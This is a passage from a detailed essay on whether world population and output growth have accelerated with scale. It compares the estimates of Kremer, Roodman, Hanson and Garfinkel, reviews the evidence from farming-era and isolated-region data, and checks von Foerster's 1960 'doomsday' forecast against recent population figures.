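With weighting, B is 1.03 (standard error 0.08) for data up to 1980 and 1.22 (0.11) if the data stop in 1960, before population growth levelled off. The printed unweighted estimates are instead higher for the longer period, at 1.43 up to 1980 and 0.91 up to 1960. These two are probably switched in Kremer's table. If he measured population in thousands, the only unit that gives sensible growth rates, an exponent of 1.43 and the K printed beside it imply growth of nearly 4% a year at the 1980 population. The recorded rate was 1.8%, and a curve that far off could not have the reported R² of 0.92.

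Kremer himself advised treating these estimates cautiously, because a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well. They suggest that growth rises roughly in proportion to population, but adding or dropping two decades can change B by 0.2 with weighting and by 0.5 without it.

### Letting shocks feed into later growth

Roodman considers even Kremer's method internally inconsistent, because it treats a random shock as affecting growth in only one period. In an accelerating economy, a shock changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth.

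Suppose an economy starts at size 1 and its growth rate each century is 50% times its size. Without shocks, it reaches 1.5 after one century and 2.625 after two. Now let a shock add or subtract 0.2 in the first century. The economy reaches 1.7 and then 3.145 if the shock is positive, or 1.3 and then 2.145 if it is negative. The gap of 0.2 from the path without shocks has grown to 0.52 above it and 0.48 below it. After more centuries, the gaps would be larger and more lopsided, with a small chance of extremely high output.

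A regression on growth over two centuries ignores how shocks build up along the way. It takes the path without shocks and adds one symmetric error at the end, so it is inconsistent with the same regression applied to each century in turn. Evenly spaced data does not help, because shocks also build up within each period. Kremer knew of the problem and noted that a fully random version of his model would be more complicated.

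Roodman's solution is a stochastic differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes from moment to moment under random shocks:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The terms are:

- Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, and dY is its change over a very short time, dt.
- s × Y^(1+B) is growth from reinvested output, with s and B as in the simpler growth equation.
- δ × Y is growth or decay at a constant percentage rate. A negative δ means that productive capacity wears out or people forget what they knew. (The δ in the idea production function is a different quantity.)
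- dW is the random part, a tiny step in a random walk that is independent of everything before it. Over t years, the steps add up to a total with variance t.
- σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks.

Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, which is s × Y^B + δ plus a shock. Over one year, the shock has a standard deviation of about σ × Y^(B/2), so larger economies have more variable growth. Roodman had no evidence for this form and chose it because it makes the equation solvable. He warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been.

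The solution, like that of the version without shocks, follows Y^(−B) instead of Y. This quantity is a Feller diffusion, a process also used to model interest rates. As *Estimating Idea Production* explains, its shocks shrink as it approaches zero, which keeps it from becoming negative. Its probability distribution after any length of time is known, so Roodman can calculate how probable each GWP figure is given the one before it, whether the two are ten years apart or five thousand. He then uses maximum likelihood to find the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole recorded sequence most probable.

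To compare this method with nonlinear least squares, Roodman generated artificial histories from his model with B set to 0.552. Each started with GWP of $1.6 billion and ran until it reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He sampled each history at 36 dates spaced like those in the real data, discarded histories in which output ended lower than it began, and applied both methods. (The main text gives the number of histories as 10,000, a footnote as 1,000.)

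| | Nonlinear least squares | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in B | +0.019 | −0.0008 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 0.136 | 0.05 |
| Share of histories in which the method found an answer | 98.8% | 97.1% |

The older method is right on average but much less precise than maximum likelihood. With a true value of 0.55, it could easily return 0.3 or 0.8. Maximum likelihood was bound to do well, as Roodman acknowledges, because the artificial data came from the model it assumes. The comparison measures the gain in precision if that model is correct, but doesn't test whether it is.

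### Estimates of B

Roodman's paper is dated June 2020 but did not appear on arXiv until May 2026. Its data end in 2019. The table gives his main estimates. The number of observations is one less than the number of dates because the first date has no earlier date to compare it with.

| Series | Start | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.518 (0.028) | 100 |
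| GWP | 1 million BCE | By decade | 0.630 (0.041) | 38 |
| GWP | 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.429 (0.042) | 97 |
| GWP (preferred) | 10,000 BCE | By decade | 0.552 (0.049) | 35 |
| Population | 10,000 BCE | By decade | 0.558 (0.068) | 37 |
| GWP per person | 10,000 BCE | By decade | 1.699 (0.335) | 35 |
| Income per person, France | 10,000 BCE | By decade | 0.945 (0.262) | 21 |

With B = 0.55, the growth rate rises by 47% each time output doubles, and it doubles when output rises about 3.5-fold. In all four GWP samples, Roodman's test strongly rejects exponential growth in favour of acceleration. The exact value of B is less certain than the standard errors suggest, because changing the starting date and the number of postwar observations moves the estimate between 0.43 and 0.63, a range four times the standard error of the preferred estimate.

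For population, Roodman's B is about half of Kremer's 1.03. The older method's average error in the simulation was 0.02, far too small to explain the difference. One likely reason is that Roodman's data include about three more decades of falling population growth. The two methods also treat large populations differently. In Kremer's weighted regression, an error of half a percentage point in fitting a ten-year growth rate counts equally at any population size, so the high modern rates strongly influence B. Roodman's model allows more random variation in a larger population, so the same error counts for less when the population is large.

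The estimates for income per person are higher because income barely changed for millennia and then rose abruptly. Both fits are poor. In the typical history simulated from either, income explodes before 6000 BCE.

Roodman also varied the data behind his preferred estimate of B, 0.552. Raising ancient output by the uncertainty factor described earlier increased B to 0.616, and lowering output by the same factor reduced it to 0.492. For a comparison with De Long's series, which ends in 2000, he first dropped the last nineteen years of his own series, which raised B to 0.595. Switching to De Long's figures then lowered it to 0.517, a change about twice as large. B stayed well above zero in all these checks.

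To connect B with research, Roodman derives an approximation for φ, the effect of existing technology on further discovery:

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

For B = 0.552, φ is 1.10 − 0.91, or about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula is easiest to understand at B = 0.5, where φ is zero. Suppose technology and all the other inputs, such as people and machines, double. Output is then four times as high, and so is spending on research. With φ = 0, four times the spending produces four times as many new ideas each year. Since the stock of technology has only doubled, its growth rate doubles. The other inputs also grow twice as fast, for the same reason. Growth has doubled while output has quadrupled, so B is 0.5.

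In this formula, research effort is an amount of output, not a number of researchers. Better technology therefore helps research in two ways, directly through φ and by raising the output available to spend on research. If we instead measure effort by the people and equipment involved, φ includes both effects and rises by one. Kremer's estimate of 2/5 and Jones's assumption of 1/2 use this second measure, on which Roodman's 0.2 becomes about 1.2. That would conflict with Kremer's argument that φ cannot exceed one, but the estimate's margin of error includes one.

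Roodman concludes that ideas have not clearly become harder to find over the long run, meaning that a given amount of spending has kept producing about the same absolute improvement. But his estimate of φ from modern American data, also with effort measured in output, is about −3. In the approximation, that would make B about 0.15, some eight standard errors below his preferred estimate. Growth would still accelerate, but far more gradually than it has since 10,000 BCE.

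Deriving φ from B requires theory, because the fit uses no data on research. The derivation assumes that every input, including population, grows out of reinvested output, that doubling all inputs other than technology doubles output, and that technology does not change how productively people reinvest in the other inputs on average. Adding a measure of research effort might not help much. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that even with modern data, such measures often fail to improve the fit over a model in which research effort has no effect. The paper also describes maximum likelihood as best suited to abundant data and recommends Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior estimates, when data are scarce. Roodman estimates four parameters from 35 observations without priors.

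### How well the model fits its own data

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and recorded GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because he fitted the parameters to that same record. GWP's percentiles at successive dates are also closely related, since an economy near the middle in one century will probably be near it in the next.

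A stricter test evaluates the model's predictions one step at a time. Given each GWP figure, the model assigns probabilities to possible values of the next one, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that distribution. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each should be unrelated to the one before.

The preferred fit passes the test for even spread with a p-value of 0.49, so a correct model would produce a spread at least this uneven about half the time. Roodman cautions that 35 observations may be too few to detect a problem. Both fits that use annual postwar data fail the same test. All four GWP fits fail the test for independence, the preferred one with a p-value of 0.007.

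The third column below gives the growth rates implied by the preferred estimates, calculated as s × Y^B + δ using output at the start of each interval. These rates show where the errors cluster.

| Interval | GWP at the start ($ billions) | Growth implied by the fit (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 1000–500 BCE | 22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
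| 1–200 CE | 78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1500–1600 | 274 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 5,318 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 1980–1990 | 20,026 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

From 1820 until the decades after the Second World War, growth was faster than the fit implies, and since about 1980 it has been slower. No single recent growth rate is improbable under the model, because the model allows for very large shocks. At the output of 2010, the model's growth rate has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for a single year and 3 points for a nine-year average. Actual annual growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. The estimated shocks are so large partly because they must account for both the Industrial Revolution and the later failure of growth to accelerate. The model treats shocks as independent, so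 it does not explain why growth stayed above the fit for a century and then below it for decades.

In the fit that starts in 1 million BCE and uses annual postwar data, an economy beginning at that date's output has a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that starting point, and the economy decayed in all but one. He offers two explanations. The model may be roughly correct, in which case humanity was very lucky, and only the lucky histories contain anyone to study them. Or the model may leave out something that kept early populations stable, such as the Malthusian link between income and population, which a model with one variable cannot represent. The second explanation requires much less luck, and it is another reason to prefer the fit that starts in 10,000 BCE, in which takeoff is almost certain.

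## Testing the accelerating trend against rival accounts

A scale effect above zero means growth has tended to be faster when the economy was larger. At least three accounts of history fit that description. Growth may have accelerated continuously, with random interruptions. It may have stayed constant for thousands of years at a time, then jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. Or the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off transition that did not continue any earlier pattern.

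### The case for each account

The main attraction of a continuous trend is its simplicity. One mechanism and a handful of parameters cover twelve thousand years. Roodman plots GWP on a chart with two logarithmic axes, counting time in years remaining until 2050. Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on this chart, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle undulations around it. (The chart flatters the trend somewhat, because counting down to a date near the singularity gives the last few decades as much width as several ancient millennia.)

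Paul Christiano defended this account in his comments on Garfinkel's review. People in most industries learn by doing, copy each other and improve on what they inherit, so he expects gradual but very noisy acceleration. He thinks the noise lasts about as long as the economy takes to double. Doublings used to take many centuries, so it hardly matters to this account whether China would have industrialised at the same time as Britain or three hundred years later.

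Garfinkel leans towards a one-off transition. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that most prominent economic historians, such as Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, favour some version of it. In his summary of Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. England also had cheap coal and a growing number of people who could read and calculate. These conditions eventually made it profitable to harness fossil fuels and do systematic research, after which growth sustained itself and spread to other countries.

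Garfinkel adds that earlier economies, unlike industrial ones, were limited by getting nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. He also finds it hard to reconcile a theory based on the number of inventors with industrialisation beginning in Britain. China had roughly thirty times Britain's population and comparable technology, but its technology barely advanced in the same period. Differences between modern countries also suggest that factors other than size can hold growth back. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history.

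Christiano objected that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies explains a sudden jump only if there is some reason they all changed at once. Garfinkel replied that these features do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that historians often describe one change as causing another. Roodman pointed out that economists use "technology" to cover institutions and culture too, and that a larger population might also improve those faster.

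The historians' opinion deserves weight mostly on why industrialisation began where and when it did, which is a different question from whether world growth had been rising for millennia. Garfinkel himself notes that historians disagree on many of the causes and that their evidence is far from great.

### Hanson's growth phases

The most developed account of separate phases comes from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. He took De Long's output series, replaced the oldest population figures with estimates based on genetics, and extended it to two million BCE, for a total of 54 data points. He then fitted a sum of exponentials:

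world output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each c sets a term's initial size. The slowest-growing term is the largest at first, and faster ones overtake it in turn. The economy's growth rate is nearly constant while one term dominates, and rises when a faster one overtakes it.

A plain sum makes every changeover fairly quick. To let the speed vary, Hanson also tried combining an old mode of growth, x, with a new one, y, as

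(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is a simple sum. Raising a above 1 makes the changeover more abrupt, and lowering it towards 0 makes it more gradual. Hanson interprets a high value as a sign that the new way of living replaced the old one, and a low value as a sign that the two helped each other. His estimate is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry.

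| Phase | Doubling time in the plain sum (years) | Largest from | Doubling time with adjustable changeovers (years) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | 224,000 | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 909 | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the plain sum, 1.7% for the adjustable version, and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But each of his models has eight free constants, while a simple hyperbola has three, so some of the improvement comes from the added flexibility. The plain sum also needs an extra phase, with a doubling time of 58 years, that he could not interpret and that seems only to smooth the changeover to industry.

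Hanson prefers the adjustable version, whose prediction we can now check. Its growth rate is an average of the rates of the old and new modes, weighted by x^a and y^a. In 2020 the weights are equal, so the economy should have been growing at about half the industrial rate, or 5.5% a year. Actual growth has been around 3%. Hanson used the version of De Long's series that credits modern growth with an extra 0.7 points for new goods, but adding those points still leaves growth below the prediction. The recent slowdown is therefore a problem for this phase model as well as for the hyperbola, as Christiano also noted.

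Roodman objects on theoretical grounds that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that our ancestors two million years ago already had a tiny industrial economy that was slowly growing to a noticeable size. The formula gives output as a function of the date, with no rule for how the state of the economy causes output to change. To explain the jumps, Hanson suggests that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that the number of chances to discover one is proportional to the size of the economy. Size would then affect when growth jumps, but not how fast the economy grows between jumps.

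### What the test against constant growth can show

Roodman rejects constant exponential growth with a likelihood-ratio test. The test compares how probable the recorded series is under the best-fitting model with how probable it is with B fixed at zero. A large enough difference is evidence that B is not zero.

But a single jump in growth can produce the same result. Garfinkel's example is a population that does not grow before 1700 and grows by 2% a year afterwards. A regression on that history gives a B significantly above zero, even though the population's size has no effect on its growth.

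A slightly more realistic example shows how misleading the estimate can be. Suppose that 4 million people are alive in 10,000 BCE and that population grows by 0.04% a year until 1750, then by 1% a year for some unrelated reason. By 1950 there are 3.2 billion people. Growth is 25 times as fast as at the start, and population is about 800 times as large. Comparing those two dates gives

B = ln 25 / ln 800 ≈ 0.48

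This is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the real world. The likelihood-ratio test rules out the view that growth had one fixed rate for the whole period, a view neither Hanson nor Garfinkel holds.

A fairer comparison would add random shocks to the phase and one-off accounts, fit them to the same data, and penalise extra parameters. Roodman argues that such comparisons need an explicit model of the errors, because any curve fits if the errors can be anything. If a curve stays below the data for a century, its errors are correlated, which suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Neither Hanson nor Garfinkel specified their errors this carefully. But by the same standard, the correlated errors in Roodman's own fits count against a smooth hyperbola.

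### Whether growth rose with size before 1500

The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about farming societies. If growth has always increased with size, it should have risen between the spread of farming and 1500, as population multiplied. If the farming era was a single phase, growth should have fluctuated around a constant rate. The one-off transition account requires only that no sustained acceleration came before the transition.

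The table gives growth rates calculated from Kremer's population data.

| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 0.058 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 0.12 |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.044 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.094 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21 |
| 1750–1900 | 720 | 0.54 |

Growth rose sharply after 5000 BCE and again after 1500, with no clear trend in between. It was slower in the first millennium CE than between 5000 and 1000 BCE, although the world had many times more people. Anyone who believes that growth accelerated continuously has to attribute this slowdown to bad luck, such as epidemics and the collapse of empires.

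Kremer argued that the trend began before industrialisation. He calculated population growth of less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until 1 CE, and 0.073% from 1 to 1600. When he weighted his regression by the length of each period, population was a significant predictor of its own growth in every sample ending after 4000 BCE. Without weights, it lost significance during the decline of Rome and again around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

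Garfinkel ran a similar regression on data from 10,000 BCE, adding one observation at a time. Without weights, B was not significantly above zero until about 1750, though it was significantly below one. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. With weights, B was significantly above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of the slow growth from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When he fitted curves directly to population levels, an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola with B = 1 from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

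He concluded that there is "very little empirical support" for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution, and that a one-off transition is at least as consistent with the evidence. He put little weight on his own regressions because the ancient figures are so unreliable, and he described the situation as one of significant ignorance.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, when the important question is whether it exceeds zero, and Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His confidence interval includes zero, but it also extends to 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate. The premodern regression is therefore strong evidence against growth proportional to population, but little evidence for or against a weaker scale effect.

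Christiano preferred to compare widely separated periods. If population had always grown at about 0.075% a year, the rate Kremer's data give for 1 to 1700, a population of 170 million in 1 CE would imply only about 92,000 people in 10,000 BCE. Kremer's figure is 4 million. Even large errors could hardly explain that gap, so growth must have been slower at some point.

This argument works against a single exponential that begins in 10,000 BCE, but not against Hanson's phase account, in which farming takes over around 5000 BCE. In Kremer's data, population grew at 0.071% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and at almost the same rate, 0.075%, over the next seventeen centuries. The evidence for acceleration thus comes mainly from the beginning of farming and the period after 1500, when a phase account also predicts a change.

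In the preliminary paper *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) found the same sensitivity to dates. Using Kremer's data up to 200 BCE, he could not reject hyperbolic growth. If that trend had continued, the world would have reached its present population around the year 1000. With data up to 1500, he found no hyperbolic growth, and the fitted curve puts the population in 2000 below one billion. He also found that a constant growth rate in each of three periods fits the record well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since then.

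Starting the data earlier does not help much. Birchenall points out that Deevey's prehistoric estimates accelerate by construction, because Deevey assumed that people occupied more and more land and lived more densely on it. Judging by the densities of recent hunter-gatherers, people who moved into temperate areas probably lived further apart, because colder regions offer less food than tropical forests and grasslands.

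The centuries after 1500 are harder to classify. Christiano considers them the best evidence for a continuous trend, because the data are better and growth rose over hundreds of years rather than jumping. Garfinkel replies that a transition could easily take several centuries, especially if it spread unevenly around the world. He also suspects that American crops such as maize and potatoes made poor land in Europe and China worth farming, and so caused much of the early population surge. That would be a lucky effect of contact between continents, although better ships helped bring about that contact.

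Roodman tested how unusual industrialisation was by fitting his model only to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 1700. Under the fitted model, output as surprising as that of 1820 had a probability of about 0.1. This is weak evidence against the model, but Roodman concluded that growth accelerations may be best seen as episodes.

### Population estimates from radiocarbon dates

Researchers can use radiocarbon dating to estimate population growth without the guesses in the long-run population series. Archaeologists collect dates for charcoal, bones and other remains from a region and count how many fall in each period. More people should leave more remains, so a rising count suggests a growing population. Researchers have to correct for the loss of older material, and the method gives only relative changes in population, not numbers of people.

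Most of the graphs that Garfinkel examined show a huge, concentrated burst of population growth, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many of them, population then levels off or falls. Growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates of world population growth from the year 1 to 1500.

Population busts were common too. Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes research that found booms followed by collapses in 10 of 12 European subregions, some of which collapsed more than once between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. At times a region lost 30% to 60% of its people, similar to the share Europe lost to the plague in the fourteenth century. Skeletons from cemeteries also indicate faster population growth after farming arrived, which provides a partial check on the method.

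Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of the dates himself. A master's thesis connected with his project re-tested Kremer's model using radiocarbon data and did not find the expected relationship between population and growth. It found a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China after the adoption of farming, with no clear long-run pattern until the last few centuries. Its author rushed much of the work and warned that it needs corrections, but expected the main results to hold.

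Christiano did not trust radiocarbon data to measure changes in growth when people were also changing how they lived and what they made. Settled farmers may leave more datable remains per person than mobile foragers, for example, which would exaggerate the burst in growth. He also noted that the bursts occur at different times in different regions, and that random fluctuations around a smooth trend can look like separate phases. Garfinkel gave a one-in-three chance that the data are almost useless for choosing between a continuous trend and a transition.

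Even if the regional bursts were real, the world total could still have accelerated smoothly. If regions took up farming at different times, world growth would have risen gradually as more of them joined in, even if larger populations were no more inventive. But stagnation for thousands of years within a large region such as China is harder to reconcile with a strong scale effect, unless that region had run into limits that new ideas could not quickly overcome.

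### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's other test compares regions instead of dates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and therefore more potential inventors, so by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

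The prediction follows from his simple model, in which population grows at the rate k × p, with k constant. With T for a region's land area, d₀ for the density in 10,000 BCE and t for the years since then, the later density d satisfies

1/d = 1/d₀ − k × t × T

A larger T brings the right-hand side closer to zero, so density rises. Extra land raises density slightly in small regions and enormously in the largest. Kremer set d₀ to 0.031 people per square kilometre, the world average in his data, and chose k so that the model matched the Old World.

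| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

(Kremer's text gives Flinders Island about 680 square kilometres, though his table has ten times as much.)

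The regions rank in the same order by technological development as by size. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several Australian technologies, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and ways to make fire, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If every order were equally likely, the chance of a match with size would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

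The densities match less well. The model predicts a sixth of the actual density for the Americas, and Tasmania may have been denser than Australia, contrary to the model's prediction, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts. A bigger problem is that matching the Old World's density requires a k of 0.0335 per billion people, about six times the value from his regression on world population. With the regression's value, the Old World would have had only 0.036 people per square kilometre in 1500, less than a hundredth of the actual figure. Kremer acknowledges that his simple research equation may be part of the reason.

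The odds of 1 in 120 also hold only if nothing else about these regions would produce the same order. Birchenall, following Jared Diamond, objects that Eurasia had better geography as well as more people. It had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and its east–west shape helped crops spread between places with similar climates. Larger areas tend to contain more species, so size could have led to earlier farming and denser populations even if the number of inventors made no difference.

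Birchenall compares the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa to separate the effect of population from that of geography. Both regions extend from north to south across the equator, had few species suitable for farming, and developed farming independently at about the same time. Africa's population was larger and grew faster, yet he finds that by 1500 the Americas had larger cities and farming that was at least as advanced. This is evidence against a strong effect of population, but it depends on using cities to measure technology. Sub-Saharan Africans worked iron, which people in the Americas did not. Sub-Saharan Africa was also not fully isolated, since some trade crossed the Sahara.

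Comparing isolated regions still provides the best evidence in this literature that population size mattered before 1500, because it does not depend on dating small changes in ancient growth rates. But it cannot show that growth rose smoothly with size. If the chance of discovering a faster way of growing increases with population, as Hanson suggested, larger regions would also get ahead through a few large jumps.

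### Whether technology produced more people or higher incomes

Kremer assumed the Malthusian link from technology to population. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested it by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

They measured technology by how long ago people in each country took up farming, because an earlier start gave a society more time to develop writing, metalworking and cities. Their regressions control for the quality of land, latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and continent. The table gives the effect of a 1% increase in the time since farming began, estimated only from countries with income data.

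| Year | Countries | Effect on population density (%) | Effect on income per person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 |

Only the effects on density, not those on income, are statistically significant. Similarly, land that was 1% more productive in 1500 supported 0.58% more people but raised income by only 0.04%.

To check whether an earlier start to farming caused higher population density, Ashraf and Galor use the number of wild species suitable for farming, which influenced when farming began but could not have resulted from later population growth. Using this number to predict the start of farming in 96 countries, they estimate that a 1% longer farming history raised density in 1500 by 2.08%.

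These results support the Malthusian link but do not prove that incomes were fixed. The standard error is 0.136, so the effect on income in 1500 could be as high as about 0.4%, nearly a third of the effect on density. The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, who often inferred population from their view of a region's economy. Ashraf and Galor also considered whether Maddison had built Malthusian assumptions into his income estimates. They gave more weight to countries with better income data, and most of the income effects remained statistically insignificant.

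The link is compatible with every account of the acceleration, because in all of them population growth can absorb most gains before industrialisation. The estimated advantage from an early start fell from 3.46% in 1 CE to 2.93% in 1000 and 2.08% in 1500, which is mild evidence against a strong scale effect within countries. If denser populations had kept inventing faster for their own use, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. They may have failed to do so partly because ideas and crops spread to latecomers.

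### What each account implies about another acceleration

If the continuous trend is right, the last century of steady growth at the frontier is a deviation, and growth should accelerate again unless the mechanism behind the trend has stopped working. Christiano draws a weaker conclusion than the fitted curve implies. He thinks history justifies "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will accelerate soon, which is still very different from assuming the future will resemble the recent past.

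Even if past growth came in separate phases, an even more dramatic change could follow. Hanson supposed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones, in which the doubling time fell by a factor of roughly 150 to 250. A similar fall from his industrial doubling time of 6.3 years would give a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His plain sum-of-exponentials model fits the past almost as well but gives a new doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Both ranges are based on three or four past jumps, including one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

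Roodman noted that a series of such exponential phases could itself lead to a singularity, because infinitely many of them could fit into a finite time. If a phase with a doubling time of two weeks lasted for nine doublings, it would end after 18 weeks. The next phase, at 150 times the speed, would double output nine times in less than a day, and all later phases together would take only minutes.

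A one-off transition cannot be extrapolated. Another acceleration would require a change as fundamental as the move to fossil fuels and organised research, and we cannot tell from the growth record whether one is coming. One commenter on Garfinkel's review suggested that the supply of transformative inventions may be limited, so that growth would eventually fall back towards zero. Garfinkel thought his findings gave less reason to expect explosive growth. But he also said that anyone convinced by the phase account should think at least one more jump is more likely than not, though he did not say when it would come.

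The chance that growth will jump in a given century depends on whether jumps occur at a constant average rate per year or per doubling of output. Suppose that growth has jumped twice in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE. A constant rate per year then gives a chance of about 2% per century. But output has doubled only about 15 times in that period, or roughly eight doublings per jump. At today's growth rate, output doubles more than four times a century, so a constant rate per doubling gives a chance of over 40%. World output has doubled nearly four times since 1950 without another lasting jump, but at one jump per eight doublings, a gap of that length would occur about 60% of the time.

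## Projecting the fitted curve and checking it against what happened

Extending a fitted curve past the last observation produces a forecast that can be checked against later data. The best-known forecast of this kind was for Friday, 13 November 2026.

### A forecast whose date has passed

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that human populations grow differently from others because people communicate. In most species, crowding leaves each animal worse off, since more animals compete for the same food. People can instead form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore let the growth rate rise with population. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

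N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is population and t is the calendar year. On this curve, population always doubles in about half the time left before 2026.87. The paper gives margins of error of 5.5 years for the date and 0.009 for the exponent, although a later article on carrying capacity reports that it gives none. Both margins are probably too narrow, because the fit treats successive population levels as independent.

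Von Foerster chose the exact day, which was also his birthday, as a joke. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a news report in *Science*, according to which he looked near the centre of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth.

The table compares the curve with the population figures in Roodman's data.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Recorded population (billions) | Growth on the curve over the previous decade (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
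|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

For three decades the curve was below the recorded population, by about 12% at most. It overtook the recorded population around 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern thinks the forecast began to fail then (*Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday*, Mapping Ignorance, 2026), but the growth rates diverged much earlier. Population grew faster than the curve in the 1960s and more slowly from the mid-1970s, and its earlier lead kept it above the curve for almost twenty more years. A check on this kind of projection should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels.

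The fitted curve projects a world population of 96 billion by 2025. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which restates United Nations projections, puts the actual population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year.

Demographers disliked the forecast from the start. The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that it would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable. Critics also pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This limit rules out an infinite population, but the curve's doubling time does not fall to nine months until 2025, when there are already more than 100 billion people. The forecast failed decades before any such limit applied, because people had fewer children.

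The 1960 paper had discussed this possibility. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control on fertility that would hold population constant. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen faults von Foerster for not allowing that people might choose smaller families. This is a fair criticism of the equation but a less fair one of the paper, which did consider a fall in fertility.

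Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster and calls it tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. Birchenall, in a 2026 commentary in *Science*, argues instead that the forecast extrapolated from "historically exceptional circumstances".

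### When hyperbolic population growth began and ended

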